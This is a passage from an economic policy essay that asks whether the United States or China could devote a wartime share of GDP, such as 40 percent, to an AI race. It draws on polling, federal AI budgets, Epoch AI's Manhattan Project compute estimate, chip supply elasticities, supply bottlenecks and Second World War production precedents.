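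The sample is also very small. The Cold War lasted forty years, but it was a single contest between two large powers, and most of the countries that spent 30 percent of GDP or more were small and had help from abroad. Israel in 1975 and probably North Korea spent more than a fifth of GDP without a major war under way, while Russia spends 7.5 percent in the middle of one. A country's size relative to its enemy and how close it thinks it is to being conquered seem to matter at least as much as whether it is at war. Since 1945, neither the United States nor China has been both much weaker than its rival and in immediate danger of invasion, so there is no record of what either would spend in that position.

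## Whether an AI race would create the same political conditions

American leaders already describe AI as a race the country must win. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the same day that losing the race to China would be "a threat to every single American". Both men were arguing against slowing AI down, and neither was asking for money, so a government that believes it must win can still decide to leave companies alone.

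Wartime spending also depended on political conditions. Americans in the 1940s faced a threat they could see, their leaders agreed about it, the burdens seemed roughly fair, the effort was temporary, and firms took part in it.

### How many people see a threat

Poll results on the AI race depend heavily on how the question is asked. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public shares the White House's view that the country must win, but respondents only had to pick a number on a scale. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) offered a choice of phrases. The AI and China Survey by American Compass, a think tank that wants the United States to trade less with China, let people answer that AI is not a race. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*,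 describes a survey by the polling firm Change Research that made people choose between stricter rules and keeping the American lead.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | How important is it that the US leads the world in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest)? | 72% chose 6 or more, 37% chose 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
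| American Compass, May 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | How important is winning the AI race? | 32% very, 18% somewhat, 10% not important, 25% "AI is not a race" |
| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Should AI have stricter rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China? | A majority chose stricter rules |

American Compass reports in its summary that 54 percent think winning is important, although its detailed results add up to 50. Either way, between a third and two-fifths of Americans seem to regard leadership in AI as a top priority. But none of these questions mentions a cost to the person answering. In 1940, Gallup asked Americans whether they would pay a special tax for defence, and 76 percent said yes. Without a similar question about AI, nobody knows how much of this support would remain if people had to pay higher taxes for it.

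Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans think China is ahead in AI, while 12 percent think the United States is. Even so, fewer than half think it is very important for the United States to lead.

### Agreement among leaders

Leaders of both parties want to keep the most advanced AI away from China, and voters support them. In the American Compass survey, 58 percent would ban all sales of AI chips to China, including half of Democrats and two-thirds of Republicans. But most voters would lose nothing from such a ban, so their support for it is poor evidence that they would make sacrifices.

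There is less agreement about what to do at home. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI rules. In Pew's poll, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 31 percent approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job.

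These attitudes could change quickly. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, finds the public much less polarized on AI than on most other issues and thinks people are waiting to see what politicians will do. If Adam Berinsky is right that most people take their view of a war from leaders they trust, a joint appeal from both parties might change public opinion substantially.

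An older poll by the conservative America's New Majority Project gives a rough idea of how much a short message can change opinion. After being asked to consider China becoming the world leader in AI, 33 percent of respondents wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. The pollsters call this a 14 percent increase, presumably meaning percentage points. That is a big shift for one prompt, but two-thirds of respondents still didn't favor such policies.

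### Who would pay, and for how long

The war gave jobs to millions of unemployed Americans, but in a May 2026 CBS News poll of 2,064 adults, most expected AI to take jobs away. A shipyard in 1942 brought a town thousands of jobs, whereas a data centre needs few workers once it is running, and its neighbours worry about their electricity bills. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent oppose new data centres in their area, including 31 percent who strongly oppose them.

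Scheve and Stasavage argue that governments taxed the rich heavily in the world wars to make up for drafting everyone else. An AI programme needs no draft, so that argument for taxing AI companies would not apply at first. A similar argument might arise if a government paid for data centres that made some people rich and put others out of work. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll already say it is very or extremely important for the government to protect American workers.

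If the government spent 40 percent of GDP on AI and the economy didn't grow, consumption would fall by about $21,000 a person. A president would have to ask people to accept that cut for a project they expect to threaten their jobs, which is a much harder request than Roosevelt's.

An AI race also has no agreed end point, whereas the war could end with a surrender. Some people expect that the first country to build a superhuman AI will gain a permanent advantage, which would end the race, perhaps within a few years. But if a rival can copy each advance within months, staying ahead means buying new chips every year for as long as both countries compete. Voters might accept a two-year programme with a definite goal more readily than an open-ended one, though no poll cited here tests this.

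### What companies want

Many firms avoided war work in 1940 until the government took over most of the risk. AI companies don't need to be persuaded to build data centres. The disagreement now is over how fast they should improve their models.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they shared his concerns. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if they were worried, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He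 also suggested they were afraid of being sued.

Anthropic and OpenAI might still join a national project. Altman says that slowing down does not mean stopping and that progress will still be rapid, and a company worried about safety might prefer a project under government control. The government could also compel firms to cooperate. The Defense Production Act of 1950, a descendant of the wartime laws, lets the president require them to fill defence orders before any others. Firms' cooperation is probably the easiest of the five conditions to meet.

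### What the government has proposed and paid for

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI equipment the highest priority rating for defence orders. It did not name a sum. The original Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, and the same share of GDP today would be about $130 billion a year.

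The Pentagon has made the largest federal request for AI since then. Its budget proposal for fiscal 2027 includes $58.5 billion for AI and military command systems, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Of this, $46 billion is for a multiyear effort to build what it calls a "sovereign AI arsenal". The military news site Defence Blog describes a new $4.2 billion programme for military AI infrastructure that had no budget before 2027.

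The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. The think tank IFP reports $320 million in awards for it and says most of the mission's funding comes from the department's regular budget. The department also wants $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers, according to FedScoop.

| Programme | Amount, $ billion | Percent of GDP | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission awards | 0.32 | 0.001 | Awarded |
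| Energy Department supercomputers | 1.2 | 0.004 | Requested; no money in the House bill |
| Military AI infrastructure | 4.2 | 0.01 | Requested |
| "Sovereign AI arsenal", several years | 46 | 0.14 | Requested |
| American AI investment in 2026, for comparison | 581 | 1.8 | Goldman Sachs forecast |

The $4.2 billion may be part of the $46 billion, so adding the rows could count it twice. Even if the Pentagon spent the whole $46 billion in one year, that would be about a third of the Manhattan Project's spending as a share of GDP, and 8 percent of what investors and companies are expected to spend.

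A broader definition of AI doesn't change this much. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* requests $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". If all of that counted as AI, it would be 0.3 percent of GDP. The Pentagon's total request is $1.5 trillion, or about 4.5 percent of GDP (DefenseScoop, 2026). The administration therefore wants to spend far more on the military, but AI and command systems account for only about 4 percent of the request.

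Much of the AI money is also uncertain. The Pentagon put $350 billion of its request, including all $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure, into a separate bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. This money would not become part of the regular yearly budget, so the Pentagon would have to ask for more once it ran out.

The Energy Department's plan shows little urgency, even though the administration presents the Genesis Mission as part of its competition with China (Liu, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, 2026). According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the department would take the $1.2 billion for supercomputers from its Office of Science, whose budget would fall by 13 percent. Governments that fear for their survival do not usually fund their response by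 cutting scientific research. The House spending bill gave the Office of Science more than the president had requested and gave the new AI office nothing.

### Control without a budget

The US government has moved much faster to control AI than to pay for it. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

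Some analysts had predicted something like this, which they called soft nationalization. They expected the government to add powers one at a time, such as inspections, approval of large training runs, limits on customers or seats on company boards, and to take ownership only as a last resort. The companies are too large to buy easily, and their AI work is hard to separate from the rest of their business. Many policymakers also believe that competition between private firms gave the United States its lead. Powers such as inspections and board seats cost taxpayers very little, so a government could gain a lot of control over AI while spending less than 1 percent of GDP on it.

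The US government has little reason to pay for AI infrastructure while investors are willing to. When OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced the Stargate data-centre project at the White House in January 2025, they said they would invest up to $500 billion of private money. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies that November. The government had to pay for most war plants in the 1940s because firms feared losing their only customer when the war ended, whereas AI companies expect to have customers and have so far convinced investors of this.

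This is a good argument against expecting a large public budget soon, but a weaker one against high total national spending. If the investment boom collapsed during a race that officials took seriously, or if they wanted far more computing power than investors would fund, the government would have to choose between paying and falling behind. If it paid, its spending would add to the nearly 2 percent of GDP that the industry already takes.

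### China's effort

China's government pays for more of the country's AI build-out. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese AI capital spending would reach as much as 700 billion yuan that year, or about $98 billion, with the government providing about 400 billion yuan. The government's portion is roughly 0.3 percent of Chinese GDP, close to the Manhattan Project's share of the American economy. The estimate is uncertain because local governments and state-owned firms do much of the spending.

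There is little evidence that China's leaders see AI as a race for survival. A 2017 plan set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, and the "AI Plus" plan of 2025 is mostly about spreading the technology through factories, hospitals and public services. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. He seemed worried about waste, which would be unexpected in a leader who thought his country had to outbuild its rival whatever the expense.

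Public statements are weak evidence, however. The United States kept the Manhattan Project secret from nearly everyone, including most of Congress, and China could be hiding a crash programme too, although the chips would be harder to hide. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that China is ordering few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy while it develops its own, and that it is probably many years behind. If he is right, a shortage of good chips limits China more than a shortage of money does.

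Talk of a race may also help to cause one. If the United States announced a crash programme because it suspected that China had one, China's leaders would have strong reason to start their own, and Americans would then take the Chinese programme as proof that they had been right. Each government would be responding sensibly to the evidence it had. According to Ben Hunt, AI companies encourage such talk to win public money.

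### Would a shock change this?

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks the government's small role will not last. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that AI's growing abilities will suddenly alarm Washington in 2026 or 2027, and that officials will realize start-ups cannot protect such powerful technology from foreign spies. He expects the leading labs to "voluntarily" merge their efforts, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a government project to be running by 2027 or 2028. He does not think the state has to own the labs, and says the arrangement could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

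His favourite precedent is the pandemic. Most officials paid little attention to Covid in February 2020, and within weeks Congress was spending more than 10 percent of GDP. American military spending also jumped after both Pearl Harbor and the invasion of South Korea, which supports his point about speed.

So far he seems to have been right that the government would take an interest in AI, but wrong about how much it would spend. Officials now step in before companies release their best models, but the largest AI request before Congress is $46 billion, a small fraction of the trillions he expected. His forecast still has another year or two to come true. The pandemic is also a less useful precedent than it looks, because most of that money went to transfers rather than chips or construction.

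Much would depend on the kind of shock. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that many commentators compared to Sputnik. RAND notes that its chatbot became Americans' most downloaded app on both Apple's and Google's stores. The US government did not start a crash programme in response. A cyberattack that shut down American hospitals and clearly came from China would be much more like Pearl Harbor, because it would have victims and a known enemy.

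An accident with an American system could have the opposite effect and build support for strict limits on AI. Garekar reports that major safety laws or global cooperation seem unlikely until there has been a serious incident. People who want strict limits and people who want a national project may therefore both need a disaster to win enough political support.

### When people fear AI itself

More aircraft made Americans safer from Germany in 1940, and hardly anyone worried that the aircraft themselves would endanger Americans. By contrast, many people think AI is itself the danger. In the September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said that AI was developing too fast in the United States, and only 8 percent said too slowly. Among Republicans, 54 percent said too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 thought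 it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

A government that fears both China and AI has to weigh one danger against the other:

net benefit of a crash programme = (fall in the chance of losing × harm from losing) − (rise in the chance of an AI disaster × harm from a disaster)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing the race would do 100 units of harm and an AI disaster would do 300. A crash programme cuts the chance of losing from 50 to 30 percent, which reduces expected harm by 20 units. It also raises the chance of a disaster from 5 to 15 percent, which adds 30 units. The government is then better off without the programme, even though it thinks losing would be terrible.

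The answer changes if China would build the same dangerous systems anyway. The chance of a disaster might then be 12 percent even if the United States held back, so the programme would raise it by only 3 points. The expected harm falls to 9 units, so the programme is worth having. Johnson and Trump reject a slowdown for roughly this reason, and their reasoning is sound if they are right about China. This also explains why people who fear AI care so much about a treaty, since an agreement that China kept would restore the case for restraint. In the New Majority poll, however, 74 percent of Americans did not trust China to keep such an agreement.

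At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that they plan to share methods for testing AI. In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

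None of this limits how much either country builds. Forlini (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that experts interviewed before the September summit doubted that Trump or Xi would accept a slowdown. In the same week as the November agreement, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Some people have compared the new channel to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. The Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years after that.

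Fear of AI could therefore exist alongside a race without stopping it. It could even add some costs, because governments would need inspectors, secure laboratories and ways to track chips. But one large data centre costs as much as many thousands of inspectors, so a country responding mainly to fear of AI would spend far less than one responding mainly to China.

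## What a wartime share of GDP would buy in AI

At 40 percent of GDP, the United States would spend $13.2 trillion a year on AI. That is about 23 times the $581 billion forecast for this year in Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The bank estimates that the world will have invested $1.8 trillion in AI between 2022 and the end of 2026. At the wartime rate, the United States would spend that sum in about seven weeks.

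China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's at current exchange rates. Its output in 2025 was 140.2 trillion yuan (Xinhua, *China's GDP grows 5 pct in 2025, hitting annual target*, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it produced 5.7 trillion yuan more than in the same months of 2025 (Xinhua, *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3*, 2026). That gives about 146 trillion yuan for the latest four quarters, or $21.7 trillion.

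| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, $ trillion a year | 33.0 | 21.7 |
| 40 percent of GDP, $ trillion | 13.2 | 8.7 |
| AI capital spending in 2026, $ billion | 581 | about 150 |
| Wartime share as a multiple of current spending | 23 | 58 |
| Data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, gigawatts | 52 | 28 |

The $150 billion for China is a rough total of capital spending by four companies. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, citing the rating agency Moody's, reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 132 billion yuan on capital projects from April to June. At that rate, they would spend nearly $80 billion in a year. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was considering spending up to $70 billion for the year, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). The total includes some spending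 unrelated to AI and excludes data centres built by state-owned firms and local governments.

China might find it easier than the United States to free the resources. It already invests more than 40 percent of its GDP every year, so it could divert money from housing and railways before cutting consumption. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reports that total Chinese investment fell from January to July while investment in AI infrastructure kept rising, so some builders and steel mills probably have spare capacity. But China's shortage is of advanced chips, which builders and steel mills cannot make.

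### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

The best-known attempt to convert a share of GDP into AI is Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI. Berg and Ho took the Apollo programme's peak of 0.8 percent of US GDP, which was then $244 billion a year, and asked how large a model it could train. They measured the training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs. The calculation goes like this:

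1. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years. A fifth goes on things other than hardware, which leaves about $195 billion a year for chips and servers.
2. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip when they wrote, delivers 22 billion FLOP per second for each dollar of its price. Chips improve by 30 percent a year on this measure, so three years of purchases provide 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 times as much computing power as the first year's alone. The total is 1.7e22 FLOP per second, where e22 means "times 10 to the power 22".
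3. The chips run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At full speed they would perform 1.5e29 FLOP.
4. In practice they manage about 40 percent of full speed, which cuts the total to 5.9e28. Calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles the speed and brings it to about 1.2e29.

GPT-4 took about 2.1e25 FLOP, so this run would be about 5,700 times as large. A second method, based on Nvidia's expected US sales, gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a run of about 3e29 FLOP. Berg and Ho's headline figure, 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, lies between the two.

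Berg and Ho thought the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, a little more than New York City uses on average. They suggested that the government could use the Defense Production Act to claim most of the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that companies already planned to install in 2027. The plants might cost $8 billion, about 1 percent of the project's three-year budget.

That power estimate looks too low. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10,200 watts, so 27 million H100s would need about 38 gigawatts, including a tenth for cooling and other overheads. Newer chips do more work per watt, which roughly halves the requirement. Berg and Ho then appear to multiply by 0.4 because the chips do only 40 percent of the calculations they could in theory. But a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of power. Without that multiplication, the project needs about 18.5 gigawatts, twice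 the gas-fired capacity they wanted to claim.

Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out how so much extra demand would affect prices. They also warn that money cannot remove every delay, since engineers have to test a training method at smaller scales before they risk a run of this size.

### Updating the estimate

Private AI spending has already reached Apollo's share of GDP. Juniewicz's estimate for AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026 was 0.8 percent of GDP, and Goldman Sachs' broader figure for the year is more than twice that. But the companies have not pooled their chips. The five largest owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Berg and Ho estimate that putting American resources under one organization would make the largest project four or five times as big, even without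 any new chips. So at Apollo's scale of spending, a government would now contribute mainly the power to merge projects, which costs little.

Their formula is easy to update. The table is based on the assumptions that chips have improved by another 30 percent since 2025 and that all the hardware from three years of spending goes into one run.

| Yearly spending | Percent of GDP | Training run, if prices do not rise |
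|---|---|---|
| $264 billion | 0.8 | 1.7e29 FLOP |
| $581 billion | 1.8 | 3.7e29 FLOP |
| $13.2 trillion | 40 | 8.3e30 FLOP |

The last row is just the first multiplied by 50, and it makes little physical sense. In Berg and Ho's second method, the country spends about $690 billion over three years on hardware that needs 18.5 gigawatts, or $37 billion per gigawatt. At a rounded $40 billion, $13.2 trillion would buy 330 gigawatts of data centres every year. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so the first year's purchases would need two-thirds of the country's power, and two years' purchases would need more than all of it. The International Energy Agency expects American data-centre capacity to grow from 52 gigawatts to 100 by 2030, according to Crowdfund Insider, which is less than 10 gigawatts a year.

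### How prices absorb the money

If a government offers 23 times as much money for chips and the factories cannot make 23 times as many, the price goes up. How far depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1 percent. Call it e. If the price is multiplied by p, the quantity is multiplied by p to the power e. Spending is price times quantity, so when spending is multiplied by S:

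p × pᵉ = S

Solving for the price gives p = S^(1/(1+e)), and the quantity rises by a factor of S^(e/(1+e)). The table shows the results for a twentyfold increase in spending.

| Supply elasticity | Quantity multiplied by | Price multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

If the elasticity of chip supply is 0.5, spending twenty times as much buys only about three times the hardware, because most of the extra money goes on a roughly sevenfold rise in the price of each chip. If the elasticity is 2, the same spending buys about seven times the hardware at about three times the price.

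For the full wartime share, S is about 23, and the quantity rises by a factor of 2.8 with the lower elasticity and 8 with the higher one. Current spending, if pooled, could buy a run of 3.7e29 FLOP, so the wartime share would buy one of between 1.0e30 and 2.9e30 FLOP. This is between an eighth and about a third of the 8.3e30 FLOP that simple multiplication gives.

These figures assume that American supply is a separate market, but buyers worldwide compete for the same chips. The United States could get more by outbidding the others. If everyone else kept spending what they spend now, its hardware purchases would rise by a factor of about 4 with an elasticity of 0.5, and 9.5 with an elasticity of 2. If China also spent 40 percent of its GDP and bought from the same suppliers, part of the trillions each country spent would only offset the other's bids. Much of the American gain from outbidding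 others would disappear, and its purchases would rise by a factor of only 2.9 or 8.1.

A higher price moves money from taxpayers to the owners of the scarce factories without using more labour or copper. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the main parts of the hardware industry as oligopolies, in which a few firms earn high margins protected by high barriers to entry. The US government could recover some of Nvidia's extra profit through an excess profits tax like the wartime one, but it could not tax a Taiwanese or Dutch supplier in the same way.

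The state could also pay the higher price for only part of what it buys. In the Second World War the government gave each copper company a quota and paid a premium of 17 cents a pound only on output above it. The premium applied to about 21 percent of the copper supply in 1943 and cost almost $25 million. Losman and colleagues cite an estimate that a higher price for all copper would have cost more than five times as much.

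The same approach would save a great deal on chips. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, current output stays at its current price, and the government pays each additional supplier just enough to cover its higher costs. The 2.7-fold increase in quantity then costs 7.3 times current spending instead of 20 times. That is about $4.3 trillion a year, or 13 percent of GDP. No official would know every supplier's costs exactly, so the saving would be smaller. But a competent government with powers over its suppliers would probably run out of things worth buying well before its spending reached 40 percent of GDP.

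### What limits supply

The elasticity of supply depends on how long suppliers have to respond. In the first few months it is close to zero for the most specialized parts, because every factory is already running and every machine has a buyer. Over five years it could be well above 1.

Supply has responded strongly so far. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent 84 percent more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Higher prices do not explain all of this increase. Epoch AI notes that American investment in computers has grown faster in real terms than in dollars, because the machines have improved. Data-centre construction has grown more slowly in real terms than in dollars, because building costs have risen.

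Supply shows some signs of strain. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside firms were late in delivering capacity. The cut was only 3 percent, but Microsoft had the money and could not spend it on time. By March, according to Wachter and Wachter, the company had also signed $197 billion of leases that had not yet begun, with start dates running to its 2031 fiscal year. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. If a government tried to spend trillions of dollars in 2027, American companies would already have claimed much of the coming years' output, and the government's first purchases would mostly displace theirs.

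Some parts also take much longer to expand than others. The table gives approximate lead times as of 2023 to 2025, and heavier demand has probably lengthened some of them since.

| Part | Main suppliers | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip plants | TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea | 3 to 4 years; TSMC's first Arizona plant took from 2021 to late 2024 |
| Lithography machines for the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker | Several years; it sold fewer than 50 in 2024 |
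| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 2 to 3 years for a new plant |
| Advanced packaging, which joins chips to memory | Mostly TSMC | 1 to 2 years; TSMC roughly doubled its capacity in 2024 |
| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | About 4 years or more from a new order |
| Grid connections for new power plants | Regional grid operators | About 5 years for American plants finished in 2023 |
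| Data-centre buildings | Many builders | 4 months at the fastest, often 2 years or more |

Lithography is probably the hardest of these to speed up. The machines use light to print circuits on silicon, and ASML, which makes them, depends on one German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors that focus the light. A chip plant can't make chips without these machines. Doubling the number of plants would therefore require ASML to expand, and before that Zeiss would have to expand and train people to polish mirrors to within a fraction of a nanometre. With more money, Zeiss could hire more trainees, but it couldn't do much to shorten their training.

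Packaging, by contrast, responded quickly when demand rose in 2023, and data-centre buildings have gone up very fast. Berg and Ho mention that Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be very impressive. But the scarcest input still sets the limit, so a government with four times as many chips, three times as much memory and twice as much power can run only about twice as much hardware.

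The government can use the Defense Production Act to get turbines for a data centre ahead of other buyers, but this does not increase the supply of turbines. The wartime A-1 priority ratings lost their value once nearly every order had one.

### Car plants and chip plants

People who expect a crash programme to overcome such limits often cite Detroit, where carmakers switched to war production within months. The output figures that Losman and colleagues reproduce are impressive but very uneven.

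| US output, 1939 = 100 | 1941 | 1943 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives and ammunition | 424 | 3,803 | 9.0 |
| Ships | 375 | 1,815 | 4.8 |
| Aluminium | 189 | 561 | 3.0 |
| Aircraft | 630 | 1,842 | 2.9 |
| Steel | 171 | 202 | 1.2 |

Aircraft output roughly tripled in the two years when the military share of GDP rose fastest. Output had started rising much earlier, and it grew by another half in 1944. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit in the spring of 1941. It delivered its first complete bombers in the autumn of 1942 and did not reach its goal of about one an hour until 1944. Ford took three years to go from the start of construction to full production, about as long as TSMC took in Arizona.

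So building new plants was not much faster in the 1940s. The American advantage then was having tools and workers that could switch to making weapons. Machine tools that cut parts for car engines could often cut parts for aircraft engines, with the same operators. Carmakers had thousands of these tools, which were free for war work once civilian car production stopped in February 1942. Weapons had also taken up only a small part of American industry before the war, so the government could multiply weapons output many times by diverting capacity from civilian use.

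Some of that is possible with chips. The most advanced plants also make processors for phones and laptops, and the same lithography machines can print either. If AI chips took a quarter of a plant's output, switching the whole plant to AI would quadruple its AI production without new machines. A ban on new phones would be the modern equivalent of the ban on new cars. But the gain shrinks as AI's share of the plants grows, and it can only happen once. Car factories can't make chips, and plants that make older chips for washing machines can't print the finest circuits.

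Foreign ownership would also make it harder for an American president to redirect chip production. Roosevelt could stop Detroit from making cars because the plants were in the United States. A president who wanted TSMC to stop making phone chips would have to persuade or pay a foreign company, and probably its government too.

### If the race becomes a war

If it took a war to raise spending to 40 percent of GDP, as it did in the 1940s, that war would probably be with China, over or near Taiwan, and would cut off the main source of advanced chips. The conditions most likely to produce a wartime share of spending would therefore also leave the fewest advanced chips to buy. Berg and Ho raise this possibility, but add that a war might also make the government push harder on AI.

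Suppose Taiwan makes 80 percent of the advanced chips the United States uses and all of this supply stops. Under the price formula with an elasticity of 0.5, buying today's quantity from the remaining suppliers would take a 25-fold increase in price, and so in spending. The whole $13.2 trillion would buy slightly fewer chips than $581 billion buys now. With an elasticity of 2, it would buy nearly five times today's quantity. The lower elasticity is much more believable for the first year or two of a war.

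The United States faced something similar in 1942, when Japan captured the plantations that had supplied about nine-tenths of its natural rubber. The government paid for a synthetic rubber industry, whose output rose from almost nothing in 1941 to more than 700,000 tons in 1944. With help from stockpiles and strict rationing, output of rubber products never fell below its 1941 level. The precedent is encouraging, but chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and American firms could build the plants with parts made at home. A new chip plant needs machines from the Netherlands and specialists who are mostly in Asia.

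In a short war, America's stock of chips would matter more than new production. Companies' existing data centres would keep working for several years, and the government could take them over or direct their use for a small fraction of 40 percent of GDP. China would start with a smaller stock and lose whatever it still gets from Taiwan, but it has more factories at home that it could convert to making less advanced chips. It is hard to say which country would be ahead after three or four years.

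### When AI spending raises the ceiling

Data centres, unlike bombers, can add to civilian output, and enough growth would raise the spending limit, which is a share of GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the services of new AI data centres could soon add about as much to US GDP as investment in them has. They base this on current rental prices and on existing data centres being nearly always busy.

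The table applies the earlier ceiling formula with today's output set at 100, the civilian floor at 60, and resources from abroad left out. For fast growth, it uses the most extreme scenario in Wachter and Wachter's model, which infers future growth from companies' current investment. Their introduction gives the extra growth by 2030 as about 40 percentage points, and their abstract gives it as up to 58. The moderate scenario adds 5 points.

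| Case | Output | Civilian floor | Ceiling | Available for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra growth | 100 | 60 | 40% | 40 |
| Fast growth, floor stays put | 140 | 60 | 57% | 80 |
| Fast growth, floor rises in step | 140 | 84 | 40% | 56 |

Without extra growth, any spending above 40 percent of GDP has to come from people who are already at the minimum standard of living. If the economy grows fast and that minimum stays fixed, the state could spend up to 57 percent of GDP without pushing anyone below it. This would double the amount available, to the equivalent of $26 trillion a year at today's prices.

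For that to happen, the growth would have to come before the race was over, since output that arrives in year five doesn't help in a contest that ends in year three. The government would have to collect the gains in taxes and keep people from consuming them, which would be difficult if voters had just heard that the economy was booming. The extra output would also have to take a useful form. Wachter and Wachter's scenarios have AI making up between 8 and 39 percent of the economy by 2030. If the growth consisted mostly of software and online services, it would not free many electricians or supply any turbines, so the physical limits would remain. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that growth from AI eventually "hits a wall" if AI and physical production depend on each other closely enough.

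Economists disagree widely about how much growth to expect from AI. Wachter and Wachter contrast their results with Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will raise productivity by a total of about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. If Acemoglu is right, growth from AI would barely raise the ceiling. Wachter and Wachter's method assumes that companies invest only as much as they expect to earn back, so its results partly reflect what executives believe. It is also of little use for estimating spending on a wartime scale, because a government racing for survival would buy data centres that no profit-seeking company would build.

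High prices make the fast case even harder. Spending 40 percent of today's GDP for three years comes to 120 units. With an elasticity of 0.5, prices would rise eightfold, and the 120 units would buy hardware worth only 15 at today's prices. To raise annual output by 40 units, each dollar's worth of that hardware would have to generate about $2.70 of extra output a year. With an elasticity of 2, the same spending would buy hardware worth 42 units, and each dollar's worth would have to generate about 95 cents a year.

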